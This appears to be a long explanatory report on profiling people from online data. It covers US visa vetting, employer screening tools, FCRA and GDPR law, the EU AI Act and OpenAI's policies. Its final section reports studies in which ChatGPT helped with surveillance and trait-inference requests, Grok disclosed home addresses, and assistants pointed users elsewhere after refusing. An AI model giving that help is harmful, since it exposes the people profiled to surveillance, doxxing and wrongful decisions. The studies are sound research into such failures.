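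The lawsuit has also produced figures on how people react to vetting. In surveys by the three unions, 264 of the 320 respondents who were not US citizens (83%) said that they had changed what they do on social media because of it. They most often removed, restricted or avoided criticism of the Trump administration or Israel. Members who felt threatened were probably more likely to respond, so the true share may be much lower. But any such change makes the screening less informative. If cautious people delete their political posts, what officers find will depend less on what applicants believe and more on whether they had heard about the checks.

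### The government's case

The State Department argues first that nobody has a right to a visa. In its September 2026 notice, it calls a visa "a privilege granted at the government's discretion", and a consular officer or the secretary of state can legally revoke one at any time. Governments have always had to judge visitors on incomplete evidence. An officer who doubts that a student intends to study can refuse the application without proving it. It would be odd to let the officer consider a bank statement but not a public post.

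Officials also have advantages over someone who profiles strangers. Applicants give their names, and most list their own accounts, which greatly reduces the risk of reading the wrong person's posts. An officer can ask about a post at an interview and hear that it was a joke or a quotation. A person makes the final decision and can also consider the applicant's documents, travel history and answers.

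The government's lawyers stress that the March 2025 cable also limited consular officers, who may revoke a visa only on "particularized information" that makes the holder ineligible under a specific provision, not on suspicion. However, the unions quote a passage from the State Department's manual that allows the department itself to revoke a visa when it only suspects ineligibility, which is called a "prudential revocation". People who lose a visa this way may also have had no interview to explain themselves in.

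Public posts can reveal real threats, and missing one could cost lives. "If we get this wrong, we get the Molotov cocktail attack in Colorado," testified Armstrong, who also mentioned the Boston Marathon bombing and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Young acknowledged the pressure on officials who do this work. These examples show how much harm a missed attacker can do, but not that searching social media would have found the attackers, especially in 2001, when social media barely existed.

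Some of the posts are unambiguous. A person who repeatedly praises a terrorist group's killings under their own name has given an officer good reason to ask questions, and perhaps to refuse a visa. Lewis (2026), in *US to vet social media of foreign journalists applying for visas*, quoted a State Department spokesperson who said the aim was to keep out people who would threaten "U.S. security, public safety or national interests". The case for screening is strongest for security and public safety. It gets weaker as officials move from threats to activism and attitudes, because there is less agreement about what they are looking for and less harm to prevent.

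Discretion can make a refusal lawful even when the officer has misunderstood the applicant, so its lawfulness doesn't show that the vetting is reliable. A student refused by mistake still loses the university place, and the country is no safer for it.

### What outsiders cannot check

No agency publishes how often its social media checks are wrong. Outsiders don't know what share of applicants the software flags, how many flags officers reject, or how many refusals depended on a post. USCIS has published the number of checks it completed, but that number doesn't show the results. The government's lawyers note that the unions' earlier complaint did not identify anyone who had lost an immigration benefit because of the USCIS programme. Such cases may be rare, or people may not learn which evidence counted against them.

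Some secrecy is reasonable, since people who knew the exact rules could avoid triggering them. When reporters asked Rubio in March 2025 how the government was finding visa holders to deport, he declined to explain because, he said, "we're looking for more people". But the risk of evasion is a much stronger reason to withhold search terms and the names of tools than to withhold totals.

Even the agencies may not know their error rates, because once they refuse an applicant, they can't find out what that person would have done. Counting the visa holders who cause no trouble would not reveal them, because almost all of those people would have caused none without any screening. Judgments about a trait like hostility are harder still to check, because no specific event would show whether they were right.

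Even without this information, the State Department could have two officers review the same accounts separately, and publish how often they agree about which applicants are hostile to the United States. Frequent disagreement would show that an applicant's chances depended on which officer read the posts, though officers who agreed could still both be wrong.

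## Screening by employers and other private bodies

Employers also judge strangers by what they find online, though they often buy the judgement from a vendor. This makes consistency easier to check, because researchers can submit the same person to a commercial tool twice and compare the results, whereas outsiders can't ask two consular officers to read the same account.

### What vendors sell

Some vendors search an applicant's public accounts and write a report that sorts posts under headings such as threats, harassment and drug use. Others, such as Humantic AI and Crystal, predict personality trait scores from a CV or a LinkedIn page. Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal, predicts how well each applicant fits a particular job.

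| Product | What goes in | What comes out | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on posts | Public posts found under the applicant's name | Flagged posts, by category | Recruiter, and the applicant if the vendor follows consumer reporting law |
| Personality prediction | A CV or social media profile | Scores for traits | Recruiter |
| Prediction of fit | A CV, a job description and records of past hiring | A score and a ranked list | Recruiter |

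When a report reproduces a flagged post, the recruiter can see if it was a joke or if the applicant was quoting somebody, but a personality score gives them nothing similar to check.

### The same person, scored twice

In *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) audited Humantic AI and Crystal by testing an assumption the vendors themselves have to make, that a person's scores should not depend on details unrelated to the job. They did not try to establish anyone's true personality.

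The researchers submitted different versions of material about the same people and compared the results. They varied the file format, the source (a CV or a social media profile), whether a CV contained a LinkedIn link, and the submission date. For each comparison, they checked whether people's ranking changed, whether scores rose or fell overall, and how much each person's scores changed. Ranking matters to employers who compare applicants with each other, while an overall shift matters to those who reject everyone below a fixed score.

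Rhea and colleagues found substantial instability in both Crystal and Humantic AI, and concluded that neither was a valid test. Crystal often gave the same CV different scores depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text. Humantic AI persistently linked people to other data, often wrongly, so an applicant's scores could be based partly on someone else's data.

Inconsistent scores can show that a tool is inaccurate even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose a tool gives an applicant 70 out of 100 for extraversion from a PDF and 40 from the same words in plain text. The applicant has only one level of extraversion, so at least one score must be wrong by 15 points or more. The same reasoning applies to a group of applicants. If the two formats are equally accurate, their errors are unrelated and their scores correlate at *r*, neither set of scores can correlate with the real trait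 at more than √*r*. If the formats correlated at 0.5, each could therefore correlate with the real trait at no more than 0.71, and the true figure could be much lower.

A stable score is not necessarily a useful one, though. A tool that scored people by the number of letters in their surname would give the same result every time without measuring their character. The chatbots that rated Facebook users' personalities were also far more consistent with themselves than with the users' own answers.

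A vendor can fix the format problem by extracting the text properly, and can stop linking applicants to the wrong pages. Differences between sources are harder to remove, because people present themselves differently on a CV and on Twitter. If the scores follow those differences, the tool is measuring how someone writes for a particular audience, and even a better model may be unable to infer their personality from that writing.

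### Later audits

The audit is four years old, and both companies may have changed their systems since. Nobody appears to have published the same stability tests for a commercial personality predictor built on a current language model. Experiments on such models suggest that the instability persists. GPT-4o's guesses about people's politics depended on whether it received a username or a link, and other models' assessments of identical résumés sometimes changed from one run to the next.

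Hilliard (2025) tested two commercial selection tools and found that machine learning could make a test more valid. But those tools used candidates' responses to images in a test, and evidence collected for selection is very different from a LinkedIn page.

The audits that employers are most likely to commission compare how a tool treats different groups, such as men and women, rather than test whether its scores are accurate or consistent. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of this kind for AI tools used in hiring and promotion (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). A tool that scored applicants at random would probably pass, because it would treat every group alike. A tool whose scores changed with the file format would probably pass too, provided that all groups used the same formats equally often.

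### Rating babysitters

In 2018 a Californian start-up, Predictim, offered parents a service that scanned babysitters' posts on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. It rated each babysitter's risk of drug abuse, bullying and having a "bad attitude" on a five-point scale. A babysitter could refuse the scan, but would probably lose the job by doing so. After press coverage, Facebook and Twitter restricted the company's access to their data, and Predictim suspended the service.

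No record shows who has a bad attitude, so neither the company nor the parents could have found out how often its rating for bad attitude was wrong. Parents have good reason to be careful about who looks after their children, and a reference from another family would have come from someone who had seen the babysitter at work.

### The Eightfold case

Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through web pages with "eightfold.ai/careers" in the address, and got no interview. In January 2026, she and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold on behalf of all US job seekers whom employers had evaluated with its tools. Neither PayPal nor Microsoft, where Bhaumik had applied, is a defendant.

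Kistler and Bhaumik (2026), in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, use the company's own website, patent and privacy policy to describe how it produces a "Match Score". A language model first compares the skills and job descriptions in an applicant's résumé with those in the vacancy. It can recognise, for example, that a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer may do similar work.

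The system then calculates more specific features, including how many of the required skills the applicant has, whether the job is a natural next step in their career, how similar their past employers are to the company that is hiring, and how likely the applicant is to join such a company. It also compares the applicant with the hiring manager and with people who have done the job well. A model trained on tens of millions of past applications combines the features into a score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, and the system ranks applicants by score.

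Eightfold presents the score as a match between a person and a particular job, which is a narrower claim than a verdict on someone's character. A résumé is also written to show what an applicant can do, so it is much better evidence for this purpose than a like or a follow. The weak point is what the model learns to predict. Eightfold advertises that it trains on "real outcomes", such as who got interviews, offers or jobs, but these are proxies for success at work. If employers in the past overlooked good applicants from unfamiliar companies, a model could predict their choices accurately and still score such applicants too low.

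According to Reuters' *AI company Eightfold sued for helping companies secretly score job seekers* (2026), the plaintiffs also say that Eightfold's profiles go beyond skills. They say the profiles describe people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert", rank the quality of their education and predict their future employers. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that the company collects social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity. They quote its privacy policy as covering inferences about people's "predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes".

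Eightfold denies much of this. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the tool uses data that candidates share intentionally or that customers provide, and added, "We do not scrape social media and the like." The plaintiffs respond that Eightfold's privacy policy confirms that the platform takes in professional data from LinkedIn, the programming site GitHub and other outside sources. The accounts may differ partly because the two sides define "scraping" or "social media" differently.

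A privacy policy shows only what a company reserves the right to do, not what it did with a particular application. Kistler and Bhaumik make their claims about their own data "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party believes but cannot yet prove. They have never seen their profiles, so they cannot say whether their scores were low or whether the scores were why nobody hired them.

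### When a profile is a consumer report

Congress intended the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 to cover reports used for employment as well as credit. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill, described a company with files on 45 million people. The files covered drinking, marital trouble and general reputation, and the company had gathered much of this information by talking to neighbours.

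Under the act's definition, as Kistler and Bhaumik quote it, information must meet three main conditions to count as a consumer report. A consumer reporting agency must communicate it. It must bear on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. And someone must use it, expect to use it or collect it to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or certain other things. "Introvert" is plainly a personal characteristic, and recruiters use the profiles to choose whom to hire. The dispute is mainly about whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency.

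The act defines an agency as anyone who, for money or as a nonprofit cooperative, regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers to supply reports to third parties. Eightfold says it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use. It argues in its latest brief, quoted in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), that "the statute does not cover every party or software that touches consumer information". It also denies compiling dossiers from outside sources or selling reports.

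The argument has some force. An employer who sorts applicants in a spreadsheet has not received a report from the spreadsheet's maker. Training a model on a billion other people's careers is also different from compiling a file on Kistler. But if Eightfold added information about her from other sources, or reused her details from one application to score her for another employer, it would look much more like an agency.

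The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the federal agencies that enforce the act, advised in 2024 that a company could count as assembling or evaluating information if it used data from public sources or other employers to generate scores. The Trump administration withdrew that guidance in 2025, Built In reports. The withdrawal did not change the statute, but the plaintiffs can no longer cite the guidance as the government's current position.

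The case has moved from a California state court to a federal one. Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it in April 2026 and replied to the plaintiffs' objections in July. On 1 October, Mills still described the main question as open. A ruling for the plaintiffs at this stage would let the case continue without establishing that their account of the facts is true.

The best-known lawsuit over AI hiring, against Workday, which also makes screening software, alleges discrimination instead. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that a federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead in June 2026. Plaintiffs suing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act need to show that they were entitled to see and dispute a report and that the company did not follow the rules. They do not need evidence that a tool treated any group worse,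 or even that a score was wrong.

### Accuracy, notice and correction

If a profile is a consumer report, the employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it plans to obtain one and get their permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, it must give them a copy and a description of their rights. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, adds that the employer must then wait a reasonable time and send a second notice if it still rejects the applicant.

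The agency must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". If people ask, it must show them the information it holds about them and name its sources, and it must investigate anything they dispute. It must also obtain the employer's promise to follow the rules. Damages can range from $100 to $1,000 per violation, so a case covering a million applicants could cost a company at least $100 million.

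These duties help more with errors in the data than with guesses that the data cannot support. An applicant who saw a report could point out that a linked profile belonged to somebody else, which is the kind of mistake Humantic AI made. They could also correct a wrong date or explain a quotation. It is much less clear how they could dispute a label such as "introvert". They could deny it, but no document would settle the matter, and every fact behind the label might be correct.

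### A manager's private question

Instead of using a vendor, a hiring manager might paste an applicant's name or posts into a general chatbot and ask whether the person seems reliable. The act probably does not cover this in most cases. The manager uses the answer inside the company and so does not supply a report to a third party. The chatbot's developer does evaluate the information, often for a fee, but it can argue that it offers a general tool and does not assemble information in order to supply reports on consumers.

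The developer's position is weaker if the chatbot searches the web and compiles a profile of a named applicant, and weaker still if the developer advertises the chatbot for screening. A company that builds a candidate-checking service on someone else's language model would face much the same question as Eightfold. No court appears to have decided how the act applies when a manager privately asks a chatbot about an applicant.

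Employers keep their existing legal duties when they use a chatbot. According to an analysis published by Bloomberg Government, the act can apply whenever data from a consumer report influences a hiring decision, whether a recruiter or a machine learning model makes that decision. A manager who pastes a background report into a chatbot would therefore still have to give the applicant the required notices. Discrimination law also still applies to the decision.

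Where the act doesn't apply, applicants may never learn that anyone asked a chatbot about them. The chatbot's answer may be no better than a vendor's report, and nobody will have a copy to check. A well-run vendor can remove information that an employer should not consider, such as an applicant's religion or pregnancy, but a manager who searches alone will see it.

### Do the tools serve employers' reasons?

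One good reason for employers to screen applicants is that, in the United States, someone injured by a worker can sue the employer for negligent hiring if it knew, or should have found out, that the worker was dangerous. Checking identity, references and relevant criminal records addresses that risk. A personality score adds little, because a low score for agreeableness is not evidence that someone will hurt a colleague. Buying the score could even create a new problem, because an employer that hires someone despite a low score may later have to explain why it ignored it.

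The best reason to search applicants' posts is to find threats to staff. If an applicant has publicly threatened to attack a workplace, the employer can see the danger without inferring anything about the applicant's personality. But violent applicants are so rare that a system predicting violence from less direct signs would mostly flag harmless people, even if it were accurate.

An employer with plenty of applicants might accept wrongly flagging some harmless ones, because it can hire somebody else. The applicants bear most of the harm, which grows when employers share a tool. Suppose ten employers each wrongly flag 5% of harmless applicants. If their errors are independent, almost nobody will be flagged by all ten. If all ten buy the same report, 50 of every 1,000 harmless applicants will be flagged by every one of them.

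Employers also have many applications to deal with, so even a modest improvement on chance can be worth paying for. It is doubtful that personality predictions provide one. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with performance in a job. If an employer could measure the trait perfectly and chose the higher scorer of two random applicants, it would pick the better worker 56% of the time. Predictions from Facebook data correlate with traits at about 0.34 on average. If a prediction is related to performance only through the trait, its correlation with performance is 0.34 × 0.2, or 0.07, and the employer would pick the better worker 52% of the time. A short sample of the actual work would directly test how well applicants do the job, and they would know they were being tested.

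## Laws and company rules on profiling people

The United States regulates guesses about people through separate laws for particular uses. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, applies when a company sells such guesses to employers. The European Union's general law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied to companies and most public bodies since 2018. Its Article 9 forbids processing data "revealing" someone's race, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, or data "concerning" their health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. "Processing" covers almost anything an organisation might do with data, from collecting it to publishing it. The GDPR does not cover purely private activity, such as asking a chatbot about a new neighbour.

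### Data that reveals a trait indirectly

The wording of Article 9 does not make clear whether it covers data from which others could only infer a political opinion, such as the fact that someone follows Starbucks. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the highest authority on EU law, considered a similar question in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. The name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could often deduce the person's sexual orientation from it.

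The case depended partly on the difference between two words in the GDPR. The regulation refers to data "revealing" political opinions, which easily covers a deduction, but to data "concerning" sexual orientation, which suggests a more direct link. The CJEU refused to give the two groups of traits different protection. It pointed out that the GDPR defines data "concerning health" as data that "reveal" something about a person's health, and reasoned that a narrow reading would defeat the law's purpose. It therefore held that Article 9 extends to data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information".

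The court's formal answer mentions only sexual orientation, although the Lithuanian judges had also asked about political opinions and union membership. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the ruling covers every trait in Article 9. That interpretation seems right, because Article 9 explicitly covers data "revealing" political opinions, which made them an easier case than sexual orientation.

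In its ruling, the CJEU did not set a minimum probability at which a clue to a sensitive trait falls under Article 9. A partner's name is strong evidence of someone's sexual orientation, but in the 2013 Facebook study even liking "Britney Spears" helped to predict whether a man was gay. If every clue that weak counted, Article 9 would cover most of what people do online.

### Wrong guesses and public posts

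Article 9 also covers wrong guesses. In July 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the CJEU held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. A company that labels a liberal as a conservative can't defend itself by saying it was mistaken. Under the opposite rule, people would have to disclose their real politics to prove that a guess about them deserved protection.

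An exception important to social media is that Article 9 does not protect data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. Under the CJEU's strict interpretation, visiting a website never counts as making data public, and clicking a "Like" button counts only if the user has knowingly chosen to show the click to an unlimited number of people, for instance through their privacy settings. The exception also covers only people's own data, so a friend's public post about your religion does not remove your protection. If a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole batch under the prohibition.

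Someone who writes "I vote Green" on a public account has clearly made that opinion public, but the invented Twitter user who publicly follows Starbucks has probably not made a party preference public. The CJEU did not rule on inferences from public likes or follows, but its test is whether the person intended to publish the data in question. That is doubtful when others infer a belief from weak evidence.

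### The Austrian Post case

Austria's postal service, which is mostly state-owned, also sold addresses to advertisers. It used opinion polls and local voting statistics to calculate how likely individuals were to be interested in advertising from particular parties, and sold some of the results to parties. EDPB's *Austrian Data Protection Authority finalises investigation into Österreichische Post AG* (2019) reports that Austria's data protection authority found in 2019 that the company was processing political opinions without consent or any other legal basis.

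The company replied that its figures were averages. According to BDK Advokati's *Austria*, a law firm's summary of one of the rulings, it argued that one cannot learn anything about a specific person from an average, or anyone's actual opinion from a likely affinity. This is reasonable as statistics, but the company had attached the estimates to named people, and the Austrian courts held that this made the estimates statements about those people. OBLIN Attorneys at Law noted that Austria's Supreme Court agreed in April 2021 that a party affinity falls under Article 9 even when it comes from anonymised polls.

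The authority fined the company €18 million in October 2019. A court dismissed the case, and a retrial in 2024 ended with a €16 million fine. Almost seven years after the original fine, Austria's highest administrative court has set the amount at €13 million and upheld the finding of gross negligence, according to GRC Report's *Austrian High Court Upholds €13 Million GDPR Fine Over Political Profiling*. The company had profiled about 2.2 million people, so the fine comes to roughly €6 per person.

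One of the people profiled, who had not consented and was offended by the political party the company had linked him with, sued and asked for €1,000 in compensation. According to JD Supra's *European Court of Justice rules on compensation and right to access*, the lower courts ordered the company to stop but refused him compensation because he had suffered only emotional distress. In 2023 the CJEU ruled that harm does not have to reach a certain level of seriousness to be compensated, but that claimants must still prove they suffered some.

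In June 2026, in a later case about a credit bureau's scores, Austria's highest administrative court confirmed that a probability assigned to a person is that person's data, whether or not it is accurate. PPC Land reports that the court relied on an earlier ruling that even a judgement such as "reliable employee" is personal data. But the court held that the general statistics used to calculate a score are not personal data. Under this ruling, someone could use the right of access to learn that a company rates them 70% likely to support a party, but not to obtain the polling averages behind that figure. The court left open whether the separate right to an explanation of automated decisions would help people obtain such statistics.

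The same court distinguished profiles from election analyses that create no personal data because they are not tied to identifiable people. Forecasting a district's vote is therefore easier to do lawfully than labelling its voters. But some forecasts also involve labelling individuals. Cerina and Duch's method starts by estimating the votes of individual account holders, so in the EU that step would probably fall under the GDPR even if only state totals were published.

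Inferences about character get less legal protection than inferences about political opinions. A label such as "unreliable" or "introverted" is personal data, so an organisation needs a legal basis for recording it and must show it to the person on request. But character traits aren't on Article 9's list of specially protected data, and a business interest may be enough to justify recording them. Protection for predictions of behaviour depends on what they reveal. A guess that an applicant will join a particular protest would usually reveal a political opinion, while a guess that they will quit within a year would not.

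### Proposals to narrow the protection

A leaked 2025 draft of EU reforms would have undone much of this by limiting Article 9 to data that "directly revealed" a trait. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that statements such as "I am Muslim" would have stayed protected, but opinions inferred from someone's browsing history would have lost their protection. Austrian Post's calculations would probably have lost it too.

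The European Commission left this change out of the Digital Omnibus, the package it published that November, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities, told journalists she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data, under which information would not be personal for an organisation that had no realistic way to identify the person. This would matter to a data broker trading in profiles without names, but would change little for a consulate or an employer, which starts with the applicant's name. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize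 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council wants to keep the existing definition.

The Commission's proposal would also permit some processing of sensitive data when organisations develop or operate AI. According to a Council of the EU document, this would apply only where the organisation does not aim to process such data but some remains anyway. The exception could help a developer whose training data includes strangers' remarks about their health, but it should not help anyone who asks a model for a person's religion, because they are trying to obtain sensitive data.

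None of this was law by late October 2026. Parliament had not agreed on a position, and noyb, the campaign group that published *Ranking*, had analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the package's privacy rules. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate a final text, so the treatment of inferred traits could change again.

### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than data. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and three of them concern inferring things about people. The descriptions in the table draw on the act and on OpenAI's customer guide, *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*.

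| Banned practice | What the ban requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | A score based on behaviour or on known or predicted characteristics over a period of time, leading to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context | Scores that lead to no such treatment |
| Predicting crime | A prediction that someone may offend, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for human assessments already based on facts linked to a crime; predictions of anything other than crime |
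| Sorting people by biometric data | An inference about race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Inferences from the content of posts, or from likes and follows |

**The ban on biometric sorting does not cover inferring politics from text or follows.** Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or physical behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. The ban would cover a system that guessed the invented user's party from a profile photograph, but not one that guessed it from the follows and the post about "our brilliant senators", even if the second system were less accurate. The GDPR could still forbid the second system, depending on the regulation's exceptions and on what the user had made public.

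The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring covers private companies as well as governments. It could apply to services like Predictim, which turned babysitters' posts into ratings for parents. The babysitters wrote the posts for friends, and a low rating could lose them work. Predictim might have answered that parents had good reason to care about drug use or bullying, so the ratings were relevant to the job and proportionate. That argument is weaker for "bad attitude", which Predictim also rated. The ban also applies only to evaluating people "over a period of time", and it is unclear whether a single scan of old posts meets that condition.

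The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling. An agency that flagged people as future attackers from their likes alone would break the law. If it also had evidence connecting someone with an actual crime, it could use AI to help officers assess that evidence. This distinction is sensible because such evidence can greatly raise the starting odds that a person is dangerous. However, agencies might add a weak fact to a profile and argue that they no longer rely on profiling alone. The ban also does not apply to predictions that somebody is "hostile" or will become an activist, since neither is a crime.

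The act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, which could include some used in security clearance checks. Neither European law offers much protection to people whom the US government vets for visas.

### Hiring and migration

The AI Act allows most screening tools but classes them as "high-risk", which imposes duties on their makers and users. The class includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. It also includes software that authorities use to assess the security risk a traveller poses or to help examine visa and asylum applications. A listed system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk, even if its score plays only a minor part in the decision.

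These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and migration systems. Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council adopted them on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert). The amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, are separate from the data protection reforms, which have a similar name.

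Once the rules apply, makers will have to keep records, design their systems so that people can oversee them, and tell customers how accurate the systems are. These duties would help with the kind of instability that auditors found in personality scores. But makers would probably struggle to state how accurately their systems predict "attitude", because there is no ground truth to check the predictions against.

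### What OpenAI forbids its customers

AI companies also set their own rules in usage policies, which customers must accept to get access. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), updated in October and effective from 20 November, forbids customers from evaluating or classifying people by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". It gives social scoring, profiling and "inferring sensitive attributes" as examples.

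OpenAI's rule goes well beyond the AI Act. It applies worldwide, covers text and follows as well as faces, and applies even if nobody is treated unfavourably. A recruiter who asks ChatGPT which party an applicant supports would break OpenAI's rules even in a country with no law against it. OpenAI's separate rule on predicting crime follows the AI Act closely, including the word "solely".

Read literally, the ban is too broad to enforce. It would cover a historian who asks about a dead president's temperament, and people who ask what their own chat history reveals about them, as the participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study did. Other items in the same list make exceptions for consent, but this one doesn't. OpenAI presumably doesn't intend to punish these users, but customers have to guess which uses are allowed.

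The policy also forbids automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas including employment, migration and law enforcement. This implies that customers may use the models in hiring if a person reviews the result. A customer can follow both rules by ranking applicants on their qualifications and leaving out their personality and beliefs. Having a recruiter glance at each personality score does not make the scoring acceptable, because human review satisfies only the rule on automation.

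OpenAI has a more specific rule for political campaigns. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* let them analyse data and trends but not assess which individual voter should receive which message. As in the Austrian rulings, working with groups is easier to justify than labelling individuals. If Austrian Post's product were made with OpenAI's models, it would break both this rule and the general one.

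### Exceptions for governments

OpenAI can give chosen partners "case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions". Its main example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement, where customers need the company's review and approval. Its 2025 policy required approval for national security and intelligence but did not mention law enforcement, so police forces now need this approval too.

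Governments can do people the most harm with a wrong guess, and they are also the customers most likely to obtain special terms. Under OpenAI's policy, customers may "never" profile individuals, but this rule is not on the list of those OpenAI will refuse to waive. Approved customers must still preserve human judgement in high-stakes decisions and may not use the models for mass domestic surveillance. But checking visa applicants' accounts might not count as domestic surveillance, and most such checks already end with a human decision.

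There are good reasons for some exceptions. Police investigating a credible threat may need to work out quickly whether its author means it, and a complete ban on judging individuals would prevent them from using AI to do so. But the policy does not commit OpenAI to publishing the exceptions it approves, so an applicant refused a visa could not tell whether the officer had used a model under an exception, in breach of the policy, or not at all.

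### Rules for customers and instructions for models

A usage policy is a contract with the customer, and the usual penalty for breaking it is loss of access, but the company has to notice the violation first. That can be hard, because a recruiter's question about one applicant looks much like millions of other questions. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes enforcement of such policies across digital services as uneven. People who are profiled can report misuse if they find out about it, but the contract doesn't give them the right to see or correct the guess, whereas the GDPR would.

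A company's policies also apply only to its own customers. Anthropic, Google and xAI set their own terms, so a vendor that OpenAI turns away can try another developer. The vendor can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, where no developer can watch for misuse or cut off access. Laws still apply to the vendor in either case.

How a model answers depends on its training and instructions, which developers may describe in a document separate from the policy. OpenAI describes them in its Model Spec, last revised in October 2026, which includes guidance on weighing privacy and harm. A model may answer a question that the policy bars the customer from asking, or refuse one that the policy allows, such as a request to summarise a senator's voting record. It usually can't verify facts that the contract relies on, such as whether the person asking is a recruiter, whether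 the applicant consented, or whether OpenAI has granted the customer an exception. Its answer is therefore based on little more than the request.

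## How AI assistants answer requests to profile someone, and how they should

ChatGPT often helps with requests that would break OpenAI's current usage policy. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) sent 110 surveillance requests to ChatGPT's public website between March and May. Of the 55 in plain language, ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 (60%). Changing the wording of a request sometimes changed the outcome.

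Across all 110 requests, ChatGPT helped with 12 of the 17 about targeting individuals, such as predicting from public posts who would join a protest, and 11 of the 16 about inferring private traits, such as health or political beliefs. In response to a plain request for a product that would secretly profile employees, it wrote a specification for estimating how likely each worker was to resign, how far they agreed with management and whether they might file a formal complaint, and added notes about data protection law. In response to another, about how to classify people's politics on a mass scale, it described which features of their language to measure and what kind of model to train, but said it couldn't provide a runnable script.

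Counting refusals would miss some of this help. When Hussain asked about an AI tool for suppressing protests, ChatGPT declined to give instructions for profiling dissidents, but then described how such a system would combine facial recognition, phone records and social media to identify organisers.

Hussain calls the study exploratory, and the 60% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The requests were developed by trial and error, and each was run only once. One person judged the answers, although two AI judges mostly agreed. OpenAI doesn't disclose which version of the model its website uses. The plain requests asked for a single paragraph, which left little room for caveats. Many requests concerned systems with lawful uses, such as camera networks, and the published examples describe methods rather than judgments about particular people.

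### Requests about named people

Journalists and researchers who have asked assistants about real people have mostly asked for facts such as addresses rather than beliefs. In *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (December 2025), Dupré reported giving xAI's chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok returned correct current home addresses for ten of them and somebody else's details for about a dozen others. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests.

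Five months later, another reporter got the opposite results from ChatGPT and Grok. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak asked several chatbots for his own details. ChatGPT found his phone number and an old address, apparently in a records request he had made in 2016. When he asked for another number, it gave him one for a different Matt Novak. Grok refused, even when he said it was a matter of life and death. These tests are small, but they suggest that people shouldn't rely on an assistant to keep refusing a request it has refused before.

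A refusal can also be easy to get around. In *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman (2026) asked four chatbots for "someone's home address", and all of them refused. He then asked two of them where else he could look. Gemini named several people-search websites, and ChatGPT listed the kinds of records and services that might contain an address.

In *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked assistants to profile 30 consenting scholars, giving only each scholar's name and affiliation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% of the time without web search, never with search and reasoning turned on, and every time in its "deep research" mode. The difference therefore came from how Google had set up each mode rather than from a fixed tendency in the model to accept or refuse profiling requests. None of the other assistants refused when they could search the web.

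Assistants often answered when they had no information about the person, so getting an answer is not evidence that it is accurate. Without web search, GPT-4o answered 90% of the requests, and none of the facts it gave about the scholars was correct. With search and reasoning, 92% of its facts were correct, compared with 4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and scholars are unusually easy to look up.

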